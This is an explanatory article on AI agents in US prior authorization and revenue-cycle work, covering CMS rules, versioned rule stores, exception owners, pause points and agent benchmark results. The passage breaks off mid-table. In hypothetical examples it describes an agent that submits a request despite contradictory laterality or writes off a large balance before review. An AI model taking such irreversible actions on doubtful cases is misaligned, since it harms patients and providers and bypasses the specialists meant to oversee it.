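# Versioned Rules, Named Exception Owners and Pause Points in Production AI Agent Workflows

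## The work, the agent and the three requirements

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers in the United States now give AI agents part of the administrative work that determines whether an insurer pays for a patient's care. A production agent is an AI model that uses software tools to do work with real consequences. In health care, it may read a patient's chart, fill in an insurer's form, telephone the insurer about an unpaid bill or file an appeal. A case can stay open for weeks or months, and the insurer can change its rules in the meantime. Organizations that run such agents therefore need one authoritative store of rules that keeps old versions, a named person responsible for each case the agent cannot finish, and a defined step at which a costly or contradictory case stops until someone qualified decides it.

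### From the doctor's order to the payment

Most US patients pay directly for only part of their care, and a payer covers the rest. The payer may be a private insurer, Medicare (the federal program mainly for people over 65) or Medicaid (the federal and state program for people with low incomes). Many people on Medicare choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which the government pays a private insurer to run their coverage. Payer rules are the conditions each payer sets for covering, authorizing or paying for a service. For many scans, operations and expensive drugs, these rules require prior authorization, which is the payer's approval before the patient receives the service.

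*CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated healthcare administration, describes this process for readers without clinical training. The request passes through eight phases on the side of the provider, meaning the clinic or hospital. The case ends when the payer issues an authorization number or the provider has exhausted every appeal. On the payer's side, a utilization-management team judges in six stages whether the service is medically necessary and covered. A nurse compares the request with clinical criteria and can approve it, hold it for more information or pass it to a physician. The physician takes the cases the nurse cannot approve and may telephone the doctor who ordered the service, in what insurers call a "peer-to-peer".

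After an authorized scan or operation, the provider still has to request payment. A coder on its staff translates the chart into standard diagnosis and procedure codes, and a biller sends the payer an itemized request called a claim. The payer compares the claim with the patient's coverage, the authorization and its contract with the hospital, and then pays it, pays part of it or denies it. It can deny a claim even for a service it authorized, for instance because the codes on the claim and the authorization differ. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) lists coding errors, inadequate coverage and administrative problems among the usual causes of denials, and changing payer policies and authorization requirements as further barriers to payment. After a denial, denial staff at the hospital find out what went wrong and either correct the claim, appeal with supporting records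 or, if the sum does not justify the effort, write it off. Hospitals call the whole process the revenue cycle.

Providers and patients appeal few denials of prior authorization. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, from the health policy research organization KFF, analyzes the first figures that insurers had to publish, which cover 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests. *Where prior authorization stands*, in the trade publication Becker's, cites KFF's figures of 14% for Medicaid managed care and 18% for marketplace plans, which people buy individually under the Affordable Care Act. Appeals were rare, but 67% succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans. An earlier KFF analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations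 in 2024*, found that 11.5% of denials were appealed and that insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. People presumably appeal their stronger cases, so these rates do not apply to the denials that nobody appealed. They do mean that a first denial is often not the right final answer, and that a provider who drops a case may be giving up money or care that an appeal would have won.

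### The federal rule on prior authorization

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, has set deadlines for part of this process in its Interoperability and Prior Authorization final rule, CMS-0057-F. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage organizations, state Medicaid programs, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), managed care plans for Medicaid and CHIP members, and insurers selling plans on the federal marketplace (CMS, 2024). The large groups it does not cover are original Medicare, employer-sponsored plans and plans on state-run marketplaces, according to the law firm Manatt in *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. The rule also excludes all drugs, including those a clinician administers.

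A separate proposal, CMS-0062-P, would add drugs. CMS (2026) released it on April 10, 2026, and comments closed on June 15, according to the health information association AHIMA's *CMS Interoperability Standards and Prior Authorization for Drugs Proposed Rule Fact Sheet* (2026). Block (2026) confirmed in *The policy behind the API must keep pace with coverage rules* that the drug provisions were still only a proposal on November 23.

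| Subject | Final rule, CMS-0057-F (no drugs) | Proposal, CMS-0062-P |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 72 hours for urgent requests and seven calendar days for standard ones, generally from January 1, 2026; federal marketplace plans exempt | From October 1, 2027: the same limits for federal marketplace plans, and limits for drugs that vary by program, many of them 24 or 72 hours |
| Reason for a denial | A specific reason, from 2026 | A specific reason for drug denials in Medicaid, CHIP and federal marketplace plans, from October 1, 2027 |
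| Electronic requests | Prior Authorization interface, generally from January 1, 2027 | Drugs under a medical benefit join that interface from October 1, 2027; pharmacy drugs use other standards |
| Published figures | Yearly; first set due March 31, 2026 | Yearly figures for drugs, starting in 2028 |

CMS last modified its page for the final rule on August 31, 2026. The page still lists January 1, 2026 for the first group of provisions and January 1, 2027 for most of the interface requirements. Exact dates vary by type of payer.

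An application programming interface, or API, lets one organization's software query another's. Through the Prior Authorization API, a clinic's software will be able to look up which services the payer covers and which documents it requires, then send the request and receive the answer. The payer must state the date or circumstance that ends an approval and give a specific reason for a denial. The rule also requires payers to add authorization data to an existing API for patients and to open two more APIs, one for providers and one for other payers.

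TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reports a survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry body, in which one payer in ten was fully prepared in November and 17% had not started. The rule does not require providers to use the interfaces, although CMS will ask clinicians in its Medicare quality program to report whether they sent at least one request that way in 2027. For some time, then, an agent that works on authorizations will have to use interfaces with some payers and web portals, faxes and phone lines with others.

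### Production agents and stateful workflows

Insurers and clinicians both already use AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, in which 84% of respondents used AI or machine learning. That figure covers uses from disease management to authorization and does not measure how many insurers let an agent act by itself. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* describes how clinicians increasingly use AI to prepare coverage requests and appeal denials.

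On the provider's side, Adonis sells AI for hospital billing. Its chief executive, Akash Magoon, told theCUBE, a video studio of SiliconANGLE Media, in September 2026 that the company's voice agents make tens of thousands of calls a week to insurers for its clients, because many insurers disclose the details of a denial only by telephone. Salonia Brown, who heads the revenue cycle at Mount Sinai Health System in New York, said in the same interview that some insurers will discuss only three claims per call, so a hundred claims take dozens of calls. Some insurers now answer with AI agents of their own. Magoon wants software to take most denied claims through to a new appeal, leaving people perhaps the 1% of claims that need clinical judgment. This is a vendor's aim, and the round numbers are illustrative.

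An agent of this sort works in a loop. The software gives the model the facts of the case and a list of tools, the model selects an action such as "request the operative note", and the software executes it and returns the result to the model for the next choice. A language model retains nothing about a case between calls, so the software has to supply the information again from a case record, which holds the facts, documents, decisions and rule versions for that case. A stateful workflow keeps such a record for every case across steps, waits and restarts.

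A stored record matters when the work has to wait for someone. On Monday the agent submits a request, and the software stores the request, the payer rule it was submitted under and the expected reply. No program has to keep running after that (a later section covers how software waits). On Friday the payer asks for a missing lab result. The software loads the record and starts a new run of the model, which can continue without asking for the chart again or submitting the request twice. Without the record, the Friday run would have only the payer's message.

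Long waits also mean the rules can change while a case is still open. Suppose a clinic requests approval for a back operation on December 18 and the payer grants it on December 23. The payer's new clinical criteria take effect on January 1. The surgeon operates on January 20, the claim goes out in February, the payer denies it in March and the hospital appeals in May. The appeal may depend on whether the patient met the criteria in force in December, while the codes on the claim have to satisfy January's billing rules. An agent that can consult only the rules in force in May could get both questions wrong.

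By the time of the appeal, the employee who knew why the team chose one code over another may also have changed jobs, and a reason that nobody wrote into the record is then lost. The hospital may have replaced the model, and the payer may have upgraded its interface. CMS proposes, for example, that version 2.0.1 of the technical guide for looking up a payer's coverage requirements should expire on January 1, 2028, with version 2.2.1 as the alternative. If only the software version that wrote a case record can interpret it, the record will be unusable after such a change.

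### The three requirements

The three requirements are a practical grouping, not a formal standard, and the case for each rests on the failure it prevents. CMS-0057-F sets deadlines and data duties for payers, but the accompanying CMS fact sheet includes no requirement for a hospital or payer to keep old rule versions, name an owner for each exception or build a step at which an agent must stop.

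A versioned rule source prevents an agent from acting on an outdated rule. It is the one authoritative store of rules, and it keeps every past version with its dates and approver. It holds both payer rules and the organization's own business rules, such as the largest balance that staff may write off without a signature. Block, who has worked in healthcare data and payer operations for 35 years, describes how payers end up applying outdated rules. A committee changes the medical policy, but the software that applies it still runs last quarter's criteria. Every message between the payer and the clinic is then technically correct, but the answer is wrong. The new federal interfaces do not fix this, because a clinic that queries one receives whatever the payer has loaded into it.

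The number of rules makes the problem worse. Block cites a study of five national Medicare Advantage insurers in 2021, which each required authorization for between 944 and 2,971 of the 14,130 services examined. Brown told theCUBE that a single payer can have 50 product lines, each with different rules. No employee can remember all of them, and an agent that relies on what its model learned in training cannot tell which version it is applying. Keeping only the newest text doesn't solve the problem because, as the back operation shows, an old case may need the old rule.

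An exception is a case that the agent cannot finish alone or is not allowed to. The second requirement gives each one an exception owner, a named person who is responsible for it until it is closed. This prevents exceptions from going unhandled, a failure that is easy to miss. The agent flags a case and stops, the software records the handoff as successful, and the case sits in a shared queue until the deadline to appeal passes.

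*3 ways AI is changing the healthcare revenue cycle* (Gayton, November 12, 2026) quotes Brown as warning that a health system is "digitizing dysfunction" if it adds AI without sound workflows and "operational owners" for the cases the software rejects. Brown says that adding the AI is easy, but that settling the governance and economics takes three to six months at the start and continuous attention afterwards, because unplanned cases keep turning up. At Mount Sinai, the operational teams helped decide which tasks to automate and which needed human judgment.

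Brown's statement and the similar argument Magoon made in August do not count as independent support for each other. The interview was part of a series that carries Adonis's name, Magoon appeared with Brown, and MedCity News' *Adonis Scores $40M for AI Platform Aiming to Boost Hospital Revenue* names Mount Sinai as a customer. Magoon's earlier piece, *Why Exception-Driven RCM Is the Only Sustainable Operating Model* (2026), advises that leadership should itself own the definition of an exception. Brown's statement is still useful as the judgment of someone who runs the work, but it includes no count of lost cases and no comparison with a hospital that lacked owners. It is also looser than the requirement here, since an "operational owner" could be a department head who may never learn that a particular appeal is about to lapse. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision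 Making*, which comes from outside the vendor's circle, finds a related gap among payers, many of which have set up no governance mechanisms to ensure accountability for their AI tools. Ownership does not settle who may decide, because some laws reserve certain denials for clinicians.

The third requirement is a pause point, a defined step at which the workflow stores the case and waits for a specialist's decision. A specialist is someone with the expertise and authority to decide the case, such as a coder, a nurse or a physician. The pause prevents the agent from taking an irreversible action on a doubtful case. Suppose the order names the left knee and the imaging report names the right. An agent told to finish the request can pick one and submit it, and the mistake is then copied into the authorization, the surgical schedule and the claim. Or the agent writes off a large balance that looked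 uncollectible, and the window for an appeal closes before anyone reviews the decision. On the payer's side, the main risk is a wrong denial. Patients can appeal, but nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials went unappealed in 2024, so most wrong denials are likely to stand.

None of the three requirements works well without the others. If nobody owns a pause point, the cases it holds go unreviewed. An owner still needs the pause point to catch a mistake before the agent makes it. A specialist who decides a paused case under superseded criteria has only added a delay. When a payer must answer an urgent request within 72 hours, the pause counts toward that limit, so the request cannot wait until Monday for the right physician.

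## Building and maintaining a versioned source of rules

To build a versioned rule source, a hospital has to find each payer's rules, translate them into a form software can apply, and keep old versions for cases that still depend on them. This work continues after the source is built because payers keep changing their policies.

### How much payers' rules differ

One payer's list of services that need authorization is a poor guide to another's. *Comparison of prior authorization across insurers* (Gupta, Fein and colleagues, 2024) applied the public policies of five Medicare Advantage insurers, collected between July and September 2021, to 14,130 services in original Medicare. The number of services needing authorization ranged from 944 to 2,971 per insurer, the range Block cites. At least one insurer required authorization for 4,044 services, but all five did so for only 239. The researchers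 copied some lists by hand and wrote a program to query insurers' search pages for others. They left out the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans because those policies were spread across too many websites, but a hospital with Blue Cross patients would have to include them.

Commercial plans vary at least as much. AJMC's *Commercial Insurer Prior Authorization Rules Remain Highly Fragmented* (2026) reports a study of the provider manuals of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare. At least one of the three required authorization for 4,645 billing codes, and all three required it for 638 of them. The insurers' criteria overlapped, but no two insurers used the same full set. Aetna looked only at the combination of services to decide whether a medical or surgical service needed authorization, while UnitedHealthcare used that criterion and four others. *Variation and Standardization in Prior Authorization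 Requirements*, which covers four insurers, found 157 codes in common out of 5,475.

These studies compare payers at one point in time and do not measure how often rules change, although the researchers in AJMC's report say that rules "change frequently". The evidence that a store needs separate entries for each payer is therefore much stronger than the evidence on the work needed to keep them current. Bloomberg Government's *Health Insurers Move to Standardize Prior Authorization Process* (2026) reports that more than 50 insurers have pledged consistent standards for submitting requests for common procedures such as CT scans and MRIs. Those standards would not by themselves make the insurers' approval criteria the same.

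### From policy text to running software

A payer's medical policy is written as text and then turned into code. *A survey of computable biomedical knowledge repositories* credits Boxwala and colleagues with a framework that divides this process into four layers. They developed it for clinical guidelines, and Block applies it to payer policy. The table shows an invented rule on lower-back MRI scans at each layer. The authors in the last column are adapted from *Data in Diabetic Foot Care*.

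| Layer | The MRI rule in this form | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative policy | The plan covers the scan for persistent pain after a recent course of conservative treatment has failed | Medical policy committee |
| Semi-structured criteria | At least six weeks of physical therapy in the past six months; no therapy needed if the doctor suspects cancer, infection or nerve damage | Clinical expert |
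| Computable knowledge | Lists of diagnosis and therapy codes, and a formula that counts the weeks of therapy | Knowledge engineer |
| Running logic | The formula inside one organization's software, connected to its local codes | Implementer |

Documents do not always fit into one layer. *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, from the standards body Health Level Seven International (HL7), treats the layers as a continuum because a narrative guideline often contains charts that already have some structure.

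Each translation can change the rule. The clinical expert has to decide how long ago "recent" can be and whether exercises at home count as treatment, and the committee may have meant something else. The knowledge engineer then chooses the codes that stand for physical therapy. If the list omits video visits, patients who had therapy by video fail the test. A formula that measures the time from the first visit to the last would pass a patient who attended only twice, six weeks apart. The implementer connects the formula to one system's local codes, and a later change to those codes can disable it. Local codes are also one reason why running logic rarely transfers to another site, according to *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction*. The store should therefore keep the policy text, the criteria and the computable form together, so someone can trace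 a wrong answer to the sentence it came from.

The best evidence on these failures comes from clinical decision support, the hospital software that reminds a doctor to order a test or warns of a drug interaction. Its alerts are also written as medical text first and then turned into code. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction. They were recruited through a professional mailing list, and the paper describes the sample as nonrepresentative. The result shows that malfunctions are familiar to the people in charge, but the survey did not measure the malfunction rate per rule.

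Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, then analyzed 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, which they gathered from interviews, an online form and system logs. Many of the causes correspond to a step between the layers:

- Eleven cases began with a faulty design. In one example, an expert meant an alert to cover all forms of the blood thinner heparin but listed the codes for only one form.
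- Fourteen were build errors, in which the design was right and the encoding wrong. A rule for patients who inhaled a steroid also appeared for patients who used it as a nasal spray.
- In ten cases, someone introduced a new code or term and nobody updated the rule.
- Seven arose when staff moved rules between computer systems, for instance from testing to live use.

Defects in the record software caused another ten failures, and the rest had less common causes, such as changed units of measurement. Of the 68 rules, 31 had worked at first and failed later. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017) attributes every malfunction it found to errors in managing the knowledge behind the rules.

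Users reported 37 of the 68 cases, and they were much more likely to notice a false alert than a missing one. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert still looked for 40. Existing patients kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell only gradually. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. Wright and colleagues estimate that the system had missed 9,774 alerts by then.

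Payer rules can fail just as silently. If an agent's rule wrongly omits a service from the authorization list, the agent raises no warning, and the hospital learns of the mistake when the claim is denied. Neither of the two studies examined payer rules, so they do not show how often this happens.

### The standards that carry payer rules

The interfaces that CMS-0057-F requires can deliver some rules directly to a clinic's software. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD) defines how a payer responds when a clinician orders a service. The response has separate codes for whether the plan covers the service, whether it needs authorization and whether the payer wants more documents. The authorization code can be "no-auth", "auth-needed", "conditional" or "indeterminate". The payer must name the missing information if the code is "conditional" and give a reason if it is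 "indeterminate". An agent that treats either of these two codes as "no-auth" is applying a rule the payer did not supply.

Documentation Templates and Rules (DTR) covers the next step, in which the payer sends a questionnaire and the clinic's software fills in what it can from the chart. Payers write the logic of these questionnaires in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a formal language for questions about patient data. In simplified form, part of the MRI rule might read:

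```
define "Had recent therapy":
  exists ([Procedure: "Physical therapy"] P
    where P.performed during
      Interval[Today() - 6 months, Today()])
```

"Physical therapy" refers to a list of codes, which CQL users call a value set. This fragment matches a patient with even one visit, so it omits the six-week requirement. `Today()` also makes the result depend on the date the software runs. To reproduce a decision from July, an auditor has to supply the original date, along with the code list and chart as they stood then.

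The DTR guide in HL7's Da Vinci series requires every reference inside a questionnaire package to name a specific version of the questionnaire, logic library or value set. It recommends that payers state the period in which a questionnaire is valid. It also requires payers to fill in, as of the current date, any value set with fewer than 40 entries, so a clinic that requests the package again in May may receive different codes from those it used in December. Storing each package on arrival, with the date, is safer than relying on the payer to recreate it.

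The standards also have versions. HL7 lists breaking changes in the DTR release notes, so a record should show the version of the payer's questionnaire and the version of the standard that the payer used to write it. According to CMS, the Department of Health and Human Services has proposed making FHIR, the HL7 data format behind these guides, and some of the guides the legal standard for electronic prior authorization across the industry. Most payers are struggling to connect their systems to the new interfaces, according to TechTarget, so the store will also have to accept PDF manuals and emailed bulletins until more of them have connected.

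### The rule record

The store needs the same facts about every rule, whatever form it arrives in. The record below shows the invented MRI rule after the payer reduced the required therapy from six weeks to four.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LUMBAR-MRI, version 2 |
| Payer and plan | Payer A, preferred-provider plan |
| Service codes | 72148, MRI of the lower spine without contrast |
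| Criteria | At least four weeks of physical therapy in the past six months; exception for suspected cancer, infection or nerve damage |
| Source document | Payer's bulletin of August 24, 2026, page 2, with a saved copy |
| Effective dates | From July 1, 2026, with no end date; compare with the date of the request |
| Recorded date | August 26, 2026 |
| Rule owner | The manager of the authorization team, by name |
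| Approver | The people who signed version 2, with the date and time |
| Superseded version | Version 1 |
| Test cases | Five weeks of therapy passes; three weeks fails; three weeks with a suspected infection passes |

The source entry should include a saved copy because a payer can replace a web page without keeping the old one. The rule owner approves the rule's content for as long as the rule exists. The approver field records who signed this particular version, and for a risky change it may include a second name beside the owner's. Test cases should include patients just above and just below each limit, and at least one patient for each exception.

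Code lists need version numbers too, because several rules may use the same list. In one case from the 2018 collection by Wright and colleagues, an engineer corrected a list of codes for coronary artery disease to fix one rule and broke another that used the same list. Linking each rule to a specific version of the list prevents this, and searching for every rule that uses the list shows engineers what else to test.

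No one should edit a stored version. To correct a mistake, staff add a new version and keep the faulty one. Wright and colleagues describe a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which an alert for lead screening in two-year-olds stopped for 850 days. The manual change log showed no edit since 2006, and a software fault had damaged the automatic log. Investigators had to restore backup tapes from before and after the failure to find that someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident. They estimate that the system missed about 177,000 alerts, many of them repeats for the same child. If the hospital had stored every version of the rule, comparing two of them would have revealed the edit.

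### Why each version needs two dates

A rule's effective date is the day it starts to apply, and the recorded date is the day that version entered the organization's store. The two dates often differ by a few days, and a retroactive bulletin can put them months apart. Database designers call a store that keeps both dates bitemporal.

With both, staff can ask: what did we know on day X about the rule in force on day Y? The store takes every version recorded by day X, keeps those whose effective period includes day Y, and returns the one recorded most recently. In SQL, the common language for database queries, this is:

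```
SELECT * FROM rule_versions
WHERE rule_id = 'LUMBAR-MRI'
  AND recorded_at <= :X
  AND effective_from <= :Y
  AND (effective_to IS NULL OR effective_to > :Y)
ORDER BY recorded_at DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Here X is a date and time, in case two versions arrive on the same day. The end date is the first day a version no longer applies, and an empty end date means the version has no known end.

Suppose the hospital records version 1 of the MRI rule on December 15, 2025. It requires six weeks of therapy and takes effect on January 1, 2026. On July 14, the hospital requests a scan for a patient who has had five weeks of therapy, and the payer denies the request on July 17. On August 24, the payer issues a bulletin that reduces the requirement to four weeks, effective from July 1. The hospital records the change as version 2 on August 26. On September 3, a member of the denial staff reviews the case.

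| Known by the end of day X | In force on day Y | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14 | July 14 | Version 1, six weeks | By the rule the hospital knew, the patient did not qualify |
| September 3 | July 14 | Version 2, four weeks | The patient qualifies, and the hospital has grounds for an appeal |
| September 3 | June 20 | Version 1, six weeks | A request from June gains nothing from the bulletin |

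If the hospital kept only effective dates and replaced the old text, an auditor would see a four-week rule for July and conclude that staff had misjudged the patient's eligibility. If it kept only recorded dates, a lookup for July would return the six-week rule, and the hospital would miss the appeal.

The hospital should also search for other cases affected by the new version. Any request dated July 1 or later that the payer denied under version 1 may now deserve an appeal, and the hospital can find these requests if its case records include the rule version. Retroactive changes can also make a rule stricter. The hospital may then have to defend a request that met every published condition when the hospital sent it, and it can use the results of the query for what it knew that day as evidence.

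A correction that applies only to a past period needs an end date. If someone learns in October that the payer required eight weeks during May, the new version must run from May 1 to June 1. Without an end date, it would override version 2 for every date since July, because the query selects the version recorded last.

### Which date selects the version

The query needs a day Y, and a case has several dates that could be used. The date of service usually suits billing rules, such as which codes a claim may carry. Medical criteria for an authorization more naturally follow the date of the request or of the payer's decision, since the service has not yet happened. An appeal deadline normally runs from the denial. The hospital's own business rules, such as a write-off limit, follow the date someone makes the decision.

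The rule owner should check these defaults against the law, the contract and the payer's manual. In the MRI example, a request made on June 29 that the payer decided on July 2 falls under the six-week or the four-week rule, depending on which date counts. If a patient enters the hospital on December 29 and leaves on January 4, and the rule changes on January 1, the record has to specify whether the admission or discharge date counts. When the documents don't state which date to use, the owner should ask the payer and save the answer as part of the source. Otherwise the agent will choose a date, and may choose a different one next time.

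One case can need several rule versions. The back operation described earlier was approved in December and performed in January, so the case record should list the December criteria and the January billing rule separately, each with the date used to select it.

### When two rules conflict

Two rules may conflict even when the store has the right version of each. A payer's manual might allow 14 days for a standard decision where federal law allows seven, or a hospital's business rule might require staff to write off a small balance that the hospital's contract entitles it to collect. The store therefore needs an explicit order of precedence. A reasonable default puts law first, then the contract between payer and provider, then the payer's general policy, and the organization's business rules last.

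The order of precedence applies only after someone has established that each rule covers the case. State insurance law, for example, generally does not govern an employer plan that pays its own claims. A lawyer should also read the contract, because some contracts incorporate the payer's manual and let the payer amend it, which can give a policy bulletin the same rank as the contract. Closer reading resolves many apparent conflicts. If the contract allows 90 days to file a claim and the hospital's own rule allows 60, staff can satisfy both by filing within 60. When two rules of equal rank do contradict each other, the case becomes an exception, because an agent has no authority to choose between them.

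Decision tables reveal conflicts that are hard to see in paragraphs. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, defines a format in which each row states conditions and a result. A first attempt at the hospital's MRI rule might look like this:

| Row | Weeks of therapy | Suspected cancer, infection or nerve damage | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 4 | Yes or no | Hold the request |
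| 2 | 4 or more | Yes or no | Submit |
| 3 | Any number | Yes | Submit |

A patient with two weeks of therapy and a suspected infection matches rows 1 and 3, which give opposite instructions. DMN requires the author to choose a "hit policy" for such overlaps. Under the First policy, the software uses the first matching row, so it would hold this patient's scan despite the possible infection. Under the Unique policy, no two rows may match the same case, and software can check for violations before release. The author then has to limit rows 1 and 2 to patients without a suspected serious condition. The Any policy allows overlaps if the matching rows give the same instruction.

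The same check finds gaps. If the chart contains no therapy notes, the number of weeks is unknown, and neither row 1 nor row 2 covers the patient. Software that treats the missing number as zero would hold the request for the wrong reason. The table needs a row for unknown values, where the action might be to obtain the therapist's records. Checking the table cannot reveal that its author misread the policy, so the test cases should come from the policy's original text.

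### Changing a rule

A change to a payer's policy should go through the same steps each time.

1. Detect the change. Someone has to watch each payer's bulletins, manuals and web pages, with software that saves dated copies and flags differences. A run of denials for a service the payer used to approve is a late sign that the hospital missed one.
2. Compare the new text with the stored version and list every difference in criteria, codes and dates. This step also identifies other rules that use the same code lists.
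3. Encode the new version, with its two dates and a link to the source. A second person should write the test cases from the policy text without looking at the code.
4. Test it on past cases. The software runs the old and new versions on stored cases and lists every case whose result changes. A reduction from six weeks to four should turn some failures into passes and do nothing else. The tests for other rules have to run as well. When someone accidentally edited Brigham's lead alert, the hospital had no process for checking that other rules still worked.
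5. Approve it at a level that fits the risk.
6. Release the package that passed the tests. Several organizations in the 2018 study rebuilt rules by hand in each computer system, and the copies diverged.
7. Roll back if the new version produces wrong results.

Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that relied on an employee to switch on its influenza vaccine alert each year. In two separate years the employee was on leave and the alert never ran. A rule should instead activate automatically on the effective date in its record. At another hospital they describe, automatic monitoring raised an alarm when a rule that normally ran more than 1,000 times a day stopped running. Counting how often each payer rule runs each day would catch some of the failures that users do not report.

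Later steps sometimes lead back to earlier ones. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes a similar sequence for medical recommendations, in which a failed test can reopen an earlier decision about what the source text means.

*AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers three risk tiers that can be used in the approval step. AWS wrote them for changes to AI agents, so the third column below adapts them to payer and business rules.

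| Tier | Change to an agent | Comparable change to a rule | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Minor prompt wording or logging settings | A spelling correction or a new link to the same document | Automated checks |
| 2, medium | A new tool integration, prompt structure or model setting | An extra document that the payer wants with each request | Automated checks and review by a peer |
| 3, high | More autonomy, a new category of tool, a new model or changed safety limits | New medical criteria, a higher write-off limit or a new order of precedence | Automated checks, technical lead and business owner |

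In all three tiers, automated checks run before human approval so that reviewers don't spend time on a version that fails them. When choosing the tier, the approver can judge risk better by how many past cases would have a different result, and the money or care at stake in them, than by the size of the edit. Small edits can be risky. The amiodarone failure began with one changed code, and the MRI bulletin changes a six to a four.

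AWS also warns that staff may bypass or drop a change that waits several days for an absent approver. It suggests automatic approval for low-risk changes and a backup approver for riskier ones. A payer's rule change takes effect whether or not the hospital has approved its own version, so if approval is late, the old rule is no longer a safe fallback. The agent should stop acting alone on the affected services until someone approves the new version or handles the cases by hand.

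Rollback has the same problem. AWS recommends that software automatically reverse a faulty change when quality falls below a set limit, and that teams test the procedure every quarter. If a business rule contains an error, the hospital can restore the earlier criteria as a new version with a new recorded date. But if the payer has changed its policy and the hospital has encoded the change incorrectly, the earlier criteria would also be wrong. Staff then have to withdraw the faulty version and work from the policy text until they have corrected it. In either case, they need a list of every decision the agent made under the faulty version.

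### The objection that rule libraries are too brittle

One objection to rule libraries is that maintenance cannot keep up with change. Sathianathan (2026), in *The Real Reason Revenue Cycle Automation Keeps Failing Hospitals*, argues that rules-based tools work only when the data match an expected format. In this account, hospital claims data come from several record systems, billing platforms and payer portals, coding is inconsistent, and reimbursement rules change constantly, so hospitals that use such tools end up with many exceptions and much manual work. As chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, an AI vendor, Sathianathan has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the description of messy data is plausible, and the decision-support studies confirm that rules break when the codes they rely on change.

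One reply, proposed in Foley & Lardner's *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, is to have a language model read the messy data in requests and records while a separate program applies defined rules. The same inputs then always produce the same result, so the organization can replay a decision for an auditor. The law firm wrote the piece with the founders of XY.AI, who sell such systems, and it includes no test of whether the design reduces exceptions or maintenance. Even a program that applies the rule perfectly will fail a patient if the model miscounts the weeks of therapy.

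The objection is stronger against rigid software that requires every document in one format than against keeping dated rules. An agent that can read any therapy note still cannot determine from the note whether the payer required six weeks or four on July 14. Sathianathan gives frequent changes in reimbursement rules as one reason rules-based tools fail, but those changes make the dates more important.

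Cost remains a serious problem because a large hospital deals with thousands of codes across many plans, and none of these studies measures what it costs to keep such a store accurate. Language models can reduce the labor of encoding. In the study AJMC reported, researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old model, to extract authorization rules from manuals that often run to hundreds of pages, then checked the number of codes against the manuals by hand. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* describes using language models to turn British diagnostic guidelines into executable rules. Someone still has to check the output against the source text, because a fluent translation can contain the same design and build errors that Wright and colleagues found in human work.

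A hospital can save the policy text for all its payers, with both dates, a rule owner and a link to the source, but write executable criteria only for services with many requests or large sums at stake. For a rare procedure, the agent can retrieve the dated text for a person to interpret. This keeps the history complete without the expense of encoding and testing every rule.

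## Getting the agent to follow the rules

An agent can break a rule even when the store supplies the right one for July 14. A language model generates each action from probabilities, so an instruction in its input makes the correct action more likely but doesn't rule out other actions. Developers can give an agent rules as text, through a workflow guide, or through a code gate, and these methods differ in how much they leave for the model to decide.

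The simplest way to get the agent to follow a rule is to put the rule in its instructions or in a handbook it can search. With the invented MRI rule, the agent would read that the payer requires four weeks of physical therapy and judge for itself whether the chart shows them. A workflow guide is a separate program that tracks each case's position in a graph of required steps and sends the agent the next step, such as obtaining the therapist's notes. A code gate sits between the agent and the payer and rejects the request if the case record contains no therapy dates.

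### How many cases agents finish

Two benchmarks from spring 2026 gave agents their rules as text and measured how often the agents completed healthcare paperwork correctly. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier as CHI-Bench, simulates 20 healthcare applications and includes a handbook of 1,290 documents that the researchers wrote with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine. The handbook contains procedures, software tutorials, and medical and insurance policy. The 75 tasks are split equally among prior authorization at a clinic, utilization management at a payer, and care management, in which a nurse contacts a patient and writes a care plan. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task. An attempt passed only if automated checks of the final records and a language-model judge both accepted it.

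In the May 2026 benchmark, the best of 30 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of its attempts. Each agent tried every task three times. Opus 4.6 also had the highest rate of succeeding on all three attempts, at 18.7% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did best on prior authorization, completing 29.3% of single attempts.

These scores depend partly on the judge. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Claude judge with GLM-5.2, the top score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. The benchmark also lacks a strong human baseline, so it does not show how often trained staff would meet the same standard.

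Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed attempts by cause:

| Type of failure | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent made a wrong medical or procedural judgment |
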